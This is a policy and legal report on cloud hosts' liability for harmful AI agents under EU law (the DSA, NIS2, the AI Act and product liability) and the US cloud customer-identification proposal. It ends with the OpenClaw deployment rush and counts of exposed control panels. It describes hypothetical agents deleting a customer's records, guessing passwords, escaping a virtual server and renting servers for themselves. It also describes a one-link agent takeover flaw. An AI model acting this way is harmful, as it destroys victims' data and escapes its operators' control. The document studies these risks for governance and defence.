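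If the wholesaler whose order records an agent deleted had complained to a European host on Monday, the host could have lost its exemption by doing nothing for two days, but it would not automatically have owed the wholesaler $50,000. The exemption determines only when a host is protected from liability. Whether an unprotected host must pay depends on national law, and the wholesaler would normally still have to prove fault and causation.

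It is settled law that courts can also order a host to end or prevent an infringement even when the host is exempt from liability, so the wholesaler could seek an injunction without proving that the host did anything wrong. It is also settled that a bulletproof host that advertises its services for illegal use does not qualify for the exemption, because the DSA protects only neutral providers.

### Duties for hosts and for platforms

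Article 16 requires every host, whatever its size, to offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. The host must confirm receipt of each report, decide on it in a timely and objective way, and tell the complainant the result. If it then suspends the customer's server or account, Article 17 requires it to give the customer a statement of reasons covering the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. The customer must receive this by the time the restriction starts, but the host doesn't have to send it earlier, so it can still follow M3AAWG's advice not to warn the holders of fraudulent accounts.

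Article 18 requires a host to alert the authorities promptly if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty would plausibly apply if an agent tampered with hospital equipment, but it would not apply if an agent deleted a wholesaler's records.

Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, have further duties because they also spread customers' material to the public. They must run an internal appeals system and give priority to reports from officially approved "trusted flaggers". They must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and stop processing complaints from people who frequently file baseless ones. Most small platforms are exempt.

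Renting out servers for other people's websites does not by itself make a company a platform under the DSA, so the DSA does not require an ordinary host to disconnect a repeat offender. A host that also ran a public gallery where customers shared agent extensions would probably be a platform, but only for the gallery.

### Is a running agent "information"?

The DSA defines hosting as storing information that a customer provides, and lists cloud computing as an example. An agent's program files, settings and saved notes clearly fit that definition. The agent's actions are harder to classify, because a model on another company's machines may compose each command, and the harm happens when traffic reaches the victim's computer. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that it is still unclear whether and how EU digital legislation covers AI agents.

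The wholesaler could argue that the agent does count as illegal content. The definition covers information that breaks the law "in relation to an activity", whatever its form, and Article 6 refers to illegal activity as well as illegal content. On this reading, an attacking program and its instructions are illegal content when stored on the host's disk. A narrower reading would give hosts more reason to act against a pirated film than against a cyberattack.

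The host could reply that it only transmitted the attack. Article 4 exempts a "mere conduit", a company that only carries traffic, if it does not start the transmission, choose the receiver or alter the contents. Unlike the hosting exemption, this one does not end when the company receives a complaint. A rented server includes both a disk and a network connection, and the DSA leaves services to be classified case by case. If a court treated the agent's login as mere transmission, Monday's complaint would not expose the host to damages.

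The wholesaler's reading seems better to the extent that the attacking program is stored on the host's own disk, but it is still an interpretation. The courts will probably have to provide any clarification, since the European Commission has stressed that its report on the DSA is not intended to reopen the regulation.

### A valid notice, and what "removal" would mean

A host's reporting system must let a complainant explain why something is illegal, give its exact electronic location (for a web page, the URL), provide a name and email address, and confirm that the report is made in good faith. The wholesaler has no URL to give, but the DSA also allows other identifying details suited to the type of service. So it should be enough to send the addresses, times and log lines that abuse desks already ask for, and to state that the password's owner had not permitted the login. The wholesaler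 would not need to prove that an AI agent was involved.

The host could check its traffic records to see whether the server had contacted the wholesaler at those times. But it could not tell from them whether the wholesaler had hired the customer to test its security, so diligent hosts might disagree about whether the activity was clearly illegal. An airline's complaint that an agent collected prices too aggressively would be weaker, since whether this was illegal might depend on contract terms and database rights.

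An agent already running in memory may continue after the host deletes its files, whereas an illegal photograph is gone once deleted. Deletion could also destroy the log that shows who was responsible. "Disabling access" usually means keeping the public away from content, but here the host needs to keep the agent away from other people's computers. It could do this by blocking the server's outgoing traffic while leaving the disk intact.

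According to the DSA's recitals, the explanatory passages at its start, a host's response to a notice should be strictly targeted. This favours blocking traffic over closing the customer's account. The recitals also recommend sending complaints to whichever provider can act against the specific item. For an agent, that might be the model provider, but the wholesaler cannot tell which company that is.

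The DSA does not define "expeditiously" in hours. A court might accept a 24-hour wait like AWS's in a spam case but expect faster action during a break-in.

### Searching by choice and acting under orders

Article 8 forbids imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what customers store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A national law that made hosts inspect every server for dangerous agents would almost certainly conflict with it. Authorities can still impose specific duties, such as ordering a host to stop a named customer from running a particular program again. *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, explains that a host may also have to block content equivalent to something already identified as illegal. An equivalent agent is harder to recognise than a copied photograph because it could repeat an attack with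 different code and commands.

Hosts may voluntarily search for illegal content, and under Article 7 they do not lose their exemption "solely" because they do so diligently and in good faith. In *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts*, Keller (2026) doubts that this protects companies much, since a claimant could argue that the search was not diligent or that it was not the only reason the company lost its exemption.

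What a host discovers can also count as knowledge. A host that detects an agent guessing passwords and waits two days to act may be worse off than one that never looked. Privacy law limits searches too. Reed Smith's *Bridging frameworks* summarises guidelines under which voluntary detection must still comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Hetzner's monitoring of packet metadata would be easier to justify than reading customers' disks.

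Articles 9 and 10 cover orders from courts and authorities. Other laws grant the power to issue them, while the DSA sets their minimum contents and requires the host to report how it responded. An order to act against illegal content must include the reason the content is illegal and its location. An order for information must concern specific customers and can demand only data that the host controls and already collects for its service. If the agent's operator had rented the server under a false name, the authorities might receive only that name.

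### Hosts that do more than store

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed the hosting exemption twice in the summer of 2026. Its press release on the June judgment, *Information society services* (2026), describes a dispute over Coyote System, a driving-assistance service that passes on users' warnings about roadside checks. The court held that a company controls such information if its algorithm determines how, in what order and under what conditions the service rebroadcasts it. The company then loses the exemption, even if it does not know what the information contains.

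The July ruling concerned a €750,000 fine that Italy's communications regulator had imposed on Google over YouTube videos promoting gambling, according to the CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026). Google had reviewed the channel's theme and its most viewed or newest videos before agreeing to share advertising revenue with its creator. The court held that a company that does this knows the essential content and cannot claim to be a passive intermediary.

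Neither ruling puts the exemption at risk for a host that rents out a bare server. A host that reviewed a customer's agent before admitting it to a revenue-sharing programme would be closer to Google's position. If the host also supplied the model, a claimant could argue, as under section 230, that the agent's commands were the host's own information, which the exemption does not cover. Both judgments interpret the older E-Commerce Directive. The DSA largely preserved that directive's exemption, so the judgments probably apply to the DSA too, but this is not settled. Matheson adds that a company outside the exemption cannot rely on the ban on general monitoring either.

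### Russmedia and personal data

In August 2018, an unidentified person posted a false advertisement for a woman's sexual services on a Romanian online marketplace, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia, which owned the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. She sued, and the first court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then sided with Russmedia because it considered the company a mere host.

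The CJEU disagreed in December 2025. According to its *Data protection* (2025), the court held that Russmedia was a controller under the GDPR, meaning that it helped decide why and how the site used personal data. The company therefore had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It also had to check that the advertiser was the person described or, normally, had that person's explicit consent. The hosting exemption did not release Russmedia from these duties.

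The judges relied on the fact that Russmedia organised the advertisements, allowed anonymous ones, and had terms that let it reuse them and transfer them to partners. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, finds it unclear how many of these features a company must have to count as a controller. The court also said that the required checks are not general monitoring, but it did not explain why, even though a site may have to scan every advertisement to find the sensitive ones.

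It is settled that a controller could not use the E-Commerce Directive's exemption to avoid its GDPR duties. The DSA uses different wording to describe its relationship with the GDPR, and Keller considers whether a court could reach a different result under the DSA. She gives seven arguments for limiting the ruling but finds none entirely convincing on its own.

An ordinary host usually has a better argument. If it stores data only on a customer's instructions, it is a processor, which has fewer duties. *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025), a commentary by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, argues that processor status strongly suggests a passive role and therefore continued protection under the DSA. This is an interpretation, but it fits the facts of the case, since Russmedia did far more than rent out storage.

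If an agent published a stranger's medical history from a rented server, the host would probably not have been required to check the material before publication, but it would have to act on a clear complaint. A host that displayed agents' output in its own public gallery and reserved the right to reuse it would be in a position closer to Russmedia's. DigitalOcean's right to keep relevant content from its Gradient model service could make it a controller for its own use of that content, without making it responsible for everything the customer publishes.

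### NIS2 and the AI Act

The NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law that member states implement through national legislation, deals mainly with the security of a cloud company's own systems. It generally covers companies with at least 50 employees or more than about €10 million in turnover. They must assess risks, control access to their systems, prepare for incidents and check their suppliers' security. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, normally, a final report a month later. Fines for the largest companies can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

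An agent that escaped from its virtual server and read other customers' data would probably trigger those reports. An agent that attacked the wholesaler from an ordinary rented server probably would not, because hosts only have to report incidents that significantly affect their own services. NIS2 requires domain companies to verify who registers a name, but it does not require hosts to verify who rents a server.

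The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives no enforcement role to a host that only rents out servers. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists the companies the Act applies to as providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems. A provider develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses one, while such a host does neither. The Act leaves the DSA's liability exemptions intact.

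A host that publishes an agent installation might count as a distributor, or as a provider if it markets the agent as its own. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and a general-purpose assistant is not automatically high-risk. If a customer turned such an assistant into a recruitment tool, the customer would probably bear the main responsibility.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also postponed those duties, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

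### Ready-made agents as products

A host that offers a one-click installation may face more risk under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It requires a manufacturer to pay for damage caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so they might not cover a host's existing installation until the host releases a substantially new version.

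Software can be a product under EU product liability law. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists AI systems and software used over the internet among the products covered. Source code alone is not a product, and free open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

That exemption might not protect a host. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software, even though the original developers are not. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it.

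A claimant could argue that the whole installation is DigitalOcean's product, because the company packages the agent and charges for the server. DigitalOcean could answer that it sells a hosting service, which the directive does not generally treat as a product. It could also argue, as it might in an American court, that the agent is someone else's work. The claimant's argument would be stronger if the host had modified the program or sold it under its own brand, but courts would still have to interpret how the directive applies to such packages.

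Who connected the model to the agent could matter too. heise online's *Software providers beware* explains that connected services count as components if the manufacturer controls their integration into the product. A host that built its own model service into the agent would therefore find it harder to blame the model than a host whose customer had added an API key for another company's model.

Even if the host counted as a manufacturer, only individuals, not companies, could claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage, including injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. If a defective agent destroyed the only copy of a family's photographs, the family might have a claim, and the host could not exclude that liability in its terms of service. The wholesaler would have no claim under the directive for the loss of its order records.

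## Identifying cloud customers: the US rule and its limits for agents

The wholesaler whose records an agent deleted has its best claim against the agent's operator, but the operator rented the server under a false name. Customer identification, or "know your customer" (KYC), means checking who a customer is before or while serving them, as banks do. The US government has been working since 2021 on a rule that would require hosts to do this, but has not put one into force. Its 2024 proposal would cover even the cheapest server, but only if a foreigner rents it. The proposal's AI provisions concern the training of very large models.

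### From a 2021 order to a 2024 proposal

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Commerce Department to make American server hosts verify their foreign customers' identities. Foreign hackers could rent a server briefly, move to another and destroy the evidence before investigators obtained any records. The department took its first step that September with an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021).

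Under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, hosts would also have to report foreign customers who trained AI models powerful enough to help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined this second task with the first in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

The Department of Commerce's proposed rule would apply to American companies that offer computing on which customers can run software of their choice, including virtual servers, whole physical machines, managed services and free trials. DigitalOcean's $12 agent server would almost certainly be covered. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

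A host must first find out whether each customer is a "US person", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone located in the country. It must ask the same about anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. If they are all US persons, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account. From everyone else, the host must collect:

- a legal name, an address and the places from which the customer will use the service
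- the means and source of payment
- an email address and a phone number
- the internet address, date and time of each login or administrative action

The host must verify the customer's identity, through documents or other methods, before opening the account. It must have written procedures for when to refuse the customer, restrict the account or close it if verification fails. It must keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

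Most of this information stays with the host. Each year the host certifies its procedures to the Commerce Department and reports totals, such as how many foreign customers it has failed to verify. Investigators who want to know who rented a particular server still have to ask the host for that record.

When a host learns that a foreign customer's project could produce a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks, it has 15 days to send the department a training report. The host must give the customer's name, address and payment details. It must also estimate the number of operations in the training run, give the planned dates and describe how the customer protects the finished model from theft.

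The Commerce Secretary could also order hosts to refuse or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country where many customers use American servers for attacks. Each order lasts up to a year unless the Secretary extends it, and hosts need not comply until 180 days after the decision. That delay is far longer than the six minutes the criminal's AI agent took to set up a replacement server in TrendAI's case. The maximum civil penalty for breaking the rule starts at $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and a wilful violation can lead to prison.

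A host can avoid the identity checks if the Secretary approves its programme for deterring abuse. The programme lists warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity and complaints from victims, and sets out how the host will respond. This exemption may be more useful against harmful agents than the rule itself, because it rewards a host for watching what customers do after they sign up. The Secretary may also give a host credit for sharing threat data with other hosts or helping the police with evidence.

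### A proposal without a final rule

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. That removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports, but Trump's own 2021 order remained as a basis for identity checks. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal when it collected the text that March. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year names three priorities for BIS, on AI exports, copper tariffs and drones, but none on customer identification. This omission does not withdraw the proposal, but the department seems to have little interest in finishing it.

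### Renting chips that customers cannot buy

The government has been more active on a narrower problem: Chinese companies that cannot legally buy the most advanced American AI chips have been able to rent them in other countries' data centres. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

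The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over such rentals. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A Senate version took the same approach, and Senator McCormick's office argued in a 2025 statement that BIS had no authority to require a licence for remote use. The think tank IAPS supports the bill but objects in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The legislation was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

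A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries. One House member from each party introduced it in June, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

BIS then acted without waiting for either bill. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to the chips themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026)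 said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip launched in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far more computing power than the operator of an agent on a $12 server would use.

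### The case for checking the largest customers

The idea of identifying cloud customers for AI safety also began with very large users. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted the government to know who was training frontier models, highly capable models that could have dangerous abilities. Few developers can afford their own data centres, so most have to rent computing power. Cloud providers can cut off a customer at any time, unlike a government that wants to recall a chip after export.

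Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would identify customers whose total computing use passed a threshold, check them for fraud, keep records and report those who matched the government's high-risk profiles. The provider could calculate the total from the chip-hours it already bills. For example, a customer renting 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 290 days. Providers would have to cooperate, because a customer could otherwise stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several of them. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient.

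*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended this into four roles for companies that rent out computing power: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

 

As a securer, a cloud provider protects its buildings, its networks and its customers' models from theft and attack. To do this, it mainly needs data about its own systems, such as who has entered a data centre or logged in to a control panel. These protections could stop an intruder from taking over an agent through the provider's systems, but on a bare server the customer is responsible for the software.

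A record keeper logs who used how much computing power and when. Providers already hold most of this information for billing. After an incident, investigators could use it to trace a server to a real person, if the name on the account was genuine.

A verifier checks what customers claim about themselves and their work. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use basic hardware data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the job has used. A provider would currently need access to the customer's code and data to confirm what data went into a model or whether the customer tested it for safety. Newer "confidential computing" services might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. These checks don't help much with an ordinary agent, because its server neither trains nor runs a model.

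An enforcer limits or cuts off customers who break the rules. Heim and colleagues' examples include refusing to run an unlicensed model and disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. They compare providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding. But an airline can check a passport against a government list, while a host has no such list of agents. Proposals for agent identifiers might one day supply one.

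### Why size thresholds miss agents

Biden's order used 10^26 operations as a provisional threshold for reporting training runs, and the Commerce proposal left the figure to later rules. A small server performing 10^11 operations a second would need about 32 million years to reach that total, and a million such servers working together would need 32 years. But a single small server can run an agent today, because the model runs elsewhere.

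Even counting the model provider's computation, an agent would remain far below the threshold. A model that uses 100 billion parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word) performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At ten million tokens a day, an agent using that model would take about 137,000 years to reach the threshold.

An agent that runs its own model needs a larger machine, but even that machine would be too small to reach the rule's computing threshold in any practical amount of time. Sixteen of the chips in the earlier example, about the minimum for running the most capable models, would need almost 500 years to reach it.

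Egan and Heim deliberately left the computing power used to run models out of their proposal, which limits what the scheme can do for agents. They considered an AI system that acquires servers for itself, and recommended checking that whoever obtains computing power is a legitimate legal entity. But a check that begins at the threshold would miss such a system if it rented only small machines.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem either. Logging in with a stolen password takes no more computation than logging in with one's own. A threshold low enough to cover a $12 server would also cover servers that host blogs, online shops and school projects.

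### What identification without a threshold would add

The identity checks in the Commerce proposal have no minimum size, so they would cover a foreign operator of a single small agent. If the wholesaler's attacker had been abroad and the check had worked, the wholesaler could have asked a court to make the host reveal the attacker's real name. The check would not have stopped the agent from deleting the records on Wednesday. It might have discouraged the operator from trying, and would have made returning to the same host under another name harder.

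If a thief takes over a verified customer's account, the host's identity records would point to the victim, who may know nothing about the agent. The required login records could help, since a login from an unfamiliar IP address would suggest an intruder. They would be less useful if the thief connected through another hacked computer near the victim.

Resellers create another gap, which bulletproof hosts already exploit by renting from legitimate companies. The proposal requires foreign resellers to identify their own customers, and an American host must end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days if it knows the reseller has not corrected its failures. This is stricter than anything MaxiDed's suppliers seem to have faced. But a dishonest reseller can invent customer records, and the host sees only the reseller's account until somebody complains. The operator could also rent from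 a foreign host that the American rule does not cover.

Identifying customers adds little when they are honest but careless. Someone who switches off an agent's approval prompts has usually signed up with a real name and a working card. A verified phone number might help the abuse desk reach that person faster, but the desk would still have to find out what the agent was doing and how to fix it.

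Identifying customers without a threshold would therefore help mainly after harm has occurred, and mainly against operators who use their own accounts. It would still have some value, because victims have so little chance of recovering their losses from the host in American courts.

### Objections to the proposal

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argued that the government had not shown why it needed this rule or how it would work. Evidence that criminals rent American servers is easy to find, but the second objection is stronger. The bulletproof service Yalishanda, for instance, used Google Cloud but also Chinese and Russian hosts, to which an American identity check would not have applied.

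ITIF also feared that foreign customers would see the rule as American government interference and choose other providers. The proposal partly addresses this concern by leaving most customer records with the host. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the risk to American companies and argue that other countries need to adopt similar rules so that customers cannot move to a more lenient country. The Commerce proposal would have taken effect without an agreement from other countries to do so.

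i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the definition of a covered service could include "virtually any service provided over the Internet" that accepts users' input. That reading seems too broad, because the text requires that customers be able to run software that is not predefined. An ordinary web form does not allow that. Still, many website builders and automation tools let customers add their own code, and their owners would need a clearer answer.

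Amazon, which runs the largest cloud business, also objected to the proposal. Much of the burden would come from checking American customers, because a host cannot identify foreign customers without asking everyone. If verification cost $2 a customer, it would take a sixth of the first month's revenue from a $12-a-month server. That expense would be hardest to cover for free trials, which bring in no revenue. The exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes could spare Amazon these costs, since it already has a large security staff.

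Privacy advocates object to collecting so much information about people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. A dissident who runs a website from abroad would have to give an American company a legal name, a home address and a record of every login, and a breach or a government demand could expose all of it. The proposal requires hosts to restrict access to these records, for example by encrypting them, but not collecting the data would avoid the risk of a leak altogether. The best reply is that identity checks do not involve reading customers' files or traffic. Heim and colleagues likewise rely on non-confidential data that providers mostly have already, and they limit their scheme to very large users. Extending identification to every small server would remove that limit.

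### The cloud as a utility

Regulation could also push hosts the other way, towards serving everyone. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University proposed regulating the cloud as a utility, as governments regulate electricity and telephone networks. The usual argument for this is that a few companies control a service many others cannot do without. Utility law typically requires a company to accept all customers who meet its published terms, and to treat them alike.

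A neutrality duty of this kind protects customers from arbitrary disconnection. Atrivo got no hearing, whereas a utility would normally have to give a customer a reason, notice and a way to appeal. But if McColo's upstream providers had needed to hold a hearing first, the spammers' servers might have kept running for weeks.

The two duties can coexist if the law states when a utility may refuse service. American telephone companies must generally carry everyone's calls, but since 2021 they have had to refuse calls directly from providers missing from a federal database of companies with plans against illegal robocalls. A similar rule for hosts could allow an immediate block during a documented attack and require a hearing before permanent termination. A rule for an agent that seems dangerous but has attacked nobody would be harder to write, because a host could use that suspicion to refuse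 a competitor's agent.

Utility law has also sometimes barred companies from neighbouring businesses so that they cannot favour their own products. If lawmakers applied this to the cloud, they might stop hosts from selling access to AI models. That would help independent model providers compete, but DigitalOcean would no longer see the prompts that agents now send through Gradient.

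## OpenClaw: why hosts made agents easy to deploy

Identity checks would slow down server rentals. In early 2026, hosts were trying to make it faster to run OpenClaw, an AI agent program that had suddenly become popular, on their servers. By mid-March, at least seven cloud companies offered one-click deployment, a ready-made installation that starts the agent on a rented server with little or no configuration. In the same weeks, security companies found tens of thousands of OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach, many of them on those hosts' machines. The hosts knew about the risks, and several advertised their installations as the safe way to run the program.

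### What OpenClaw is

OpenClaw is the open-source program behind the $12 DigitalOcean assistant. According to Gordon (2026) in *‘Raise a lobster’*, it gives the user's chosen model instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to tools such as email and calendars, and a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. Users can add skills, small extensions that other people publish on a marketplace called ClawHub.

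Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the program in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, the program became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. The name changes later complicated attempts to count the servers running it.

OpenClaw can run on a laptop, but an assistant that answers messages at night needs a machine that stays on. Tencent Cloud told customers that renting a server was cheaper and more convenient than buying a Mac Mini.

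### From late January to early March

OpenClaw gained 60,000 stars on GitHub within four days of its final renaming, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*. Programmers use stars to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site. DigitalOcean had a one-click installation ready by 29 January. In a blog post updated the next day, DigitalOcean engineer Freddie Rice listed speed as the first priority and added security as the second. Smaller servers kept running out of memory while the company prepared the installation, so customers needed one that cost at least $24 a month. DigitalOcean launched anyway and had lowered the minimum to $12 by 11 February.

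Mav Levin of the security firm DepthFirst found a way to take over an agent with a single link. OpenClaw's server did not check which website was connecting to it. If a user clicked a malicious link, their browser sent the agent's login token to the attacker, who could then change the agent's settings and run commands. The attack worked even on an agent that accepted connections only from its own computer. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Managed Openclaw on Lightsail amid Critical Security Vulnerabilities* dates the public disclosure to 1 February.

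DigitalOcean's catalogue page, *Moltbot* (2026), listed version 2026.1.24-1 on the day of the fix, so a customer who installed it that day would have received a server with the flaw. Rice explained that the company built from a stable release because the newest code changed by the minute and might not work. Using a stable release is normally sensible, but it can leave customers with an older version just as attackers are learning how to break into it.

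The technology research firm Gartner called OpenClaw's security risks "unacceptable" and its design "insecure by default". Tencent Cloud, DigitalOcean and Alibaba Cloud had already launched one-click installations when Security Boulevard's *The ‘Absolute Nightmare’ in Your DMs* (2026) reported the warning in February. Steinberger had admitted he could no longer maintain the project alone. OpenAI hired him in mid-February, and the project moved to an independent foundation.

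AWS followed on 4 March by offering OpenClaw on Lightsail, its service for simple, cheap servers. *Introducing OpenClaw on Amazon Lightsail to run your autonomous private AI agents* says customers had asked for this. Channy Yun, who wrote it, had installed the program at home and found it difficult, with many security questions to settle.

### Lobster fever and official warnings

Chinese hosts marketed OpenClaw to the general public, who called using it "raising a lobster" after the program's logo. Gordon reports that nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters one Friday in March to have the company's cloud engineers install it on their laptops. China Innovation Watch counted five Chinese clouds with one-click deployment and reported that Tencent Cloud alone had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users on Lighthouse, its line of small servers. Local governments also offered funding.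 A district of Shenzhen offered one-person companies grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million), and the city of Wuxi offered up to 5 million yuan for OpenClaw projects in robotics and industry.

National authorities were more cautious. In the second week of March, Bloomberg reported warnings to government agencies and state-owned companies against installing the program on work devices. A notice on the World Internet Conference (2026) site relayed a Chinese agency's advice to tighten network controls, manage plugin sources and install security updates. The craze soon faded. In April, Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) reported that many non-technical people had discovered how much time, skill and money their own agent required.

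Belgium's national cybersecurity centre also issued a warning, and some South Korean technology companies banned the program internally. In late May, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledged productivity benefits as well as serious risks. By then Gartner had softened its position too. In its Chinese-language webinar *AI智能体与OpenClaw的安全风险与防御策略* (2026), on the risks of OpenClaw and defences against them, Gartner promised to teach companies to use the program safely, since employees increasingly wanted it.

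Hosts kept adding products. AWS now also sells OpenClaw on larger servers, on rented Macs and as a system for whole organisations. DigitalOcean added a one-click version of NemoClaw, a related program that was still an early test release. Smaller companies sold more protection. Mirantis' *amazee.ai Launches Managed OpenClaw Hosting for Secure, Sovereign AI Agent Deployments* advertises a managed service with isolation, certified compliance and a choice of data region.

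### Counting exposed servers

Several security companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw's control panel, the web page where an operator manages the agent. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of panels grew from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in under a week. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) followed a few days later. SecurityScorecard published its results on 9 February, and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives the figures for each of SecurityScorecard's methods.

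| Company | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" | 21,639 |
| Hunt.io | 3 February | Pages with either of those titles or "OpenClaw Control" | About 17,500 |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | Installations found by page title, early in the study | 24,034 |
| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | Installations found by the page's icon, at the end of the study | 40,214 |
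| SecurityScorecard | 9 February | Separate internet addresses | 28,663 |

SecurityScorecard found far more installations by searching for the icon browsers display beside a page's title than by searching for the title itself, although some of the increase was real growth during the study. The 40,214 installations shared 28,663 addresses because one address can serve several panels. Only 23,505 of them showed an active control panel.

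Other choices also affected the counts. Only 47% of the panels Hunt.io found were on the program's usual port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed the rest. Hunt.io also found fewer panels than Censys had three days earlier, even though it searched for an extra title, which suggests that the two companies' databases covered different parts of the internet. Modat started with 1,487 machines that announced themselves through a protocol meant for local networks, but could reach the control panel on only 88 of them. SecurityScorecard also runs a dashboard updated every 15 minutes, so later articles quote higher totals from the firm, such as the 42,900 in InfoQ.

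Most of the exposed pages Censys found still asked for a token, so exposure alone doesn't mean that anyone can get in. Hunt.io called all the panels it found vulnerable to the flaw fixed in January, but a page title doesn't show whether the operator has installed the fix. SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could take control of 12,812 of the 40,214 installations, or 32%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* repeats the firm's statement that 63% were vulnerable, a share that matches none of the totals above. Conscia reports that an independent researcher, Maor Dayan, found 42,665 exposed installations and confirmed that 5,194 were vulnerable.

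Hunt.io looked up the owners of 2,500 addresses with exposed panels and found that 98.6% were on cloud or hosting networks. DigitalOcean had 35% of the addresses, Alibaba Cloud 26% and Tencent 12%. InfoQ applied the same 98.6% to SecurityScorecard's 42,900. SecurityScorecard found 45% of installations on Alibaba Cloud, so the two companies disagree about which host had the most. None of these percentages describes OpenClaw users in general, because home routers normally hide laptops from internet scans, which therefore find mostly rented servers.

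### What the ready-made installations set up

Some early exposures happened because OpenClaw trusted any connection that seemed to come from the same computer. Many operators put the program behind a proxy, which receives web traffic and passes it on. If they configured the proxy badly, every visitor appeared to be local and got in without a password. DigitalOcean's *7 OpenClaw Security Challenges to Watch for in 2026* describes how the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used exposed installations to reach strangers' API keys and complete chat histories. OpenClaw now requires a login by default. Censys says that, by default, the panel accepts connections only from its own computer, but SecurityScorecard says it accepts them from the whole internet. They may have examined different versions or ways of installing the program.

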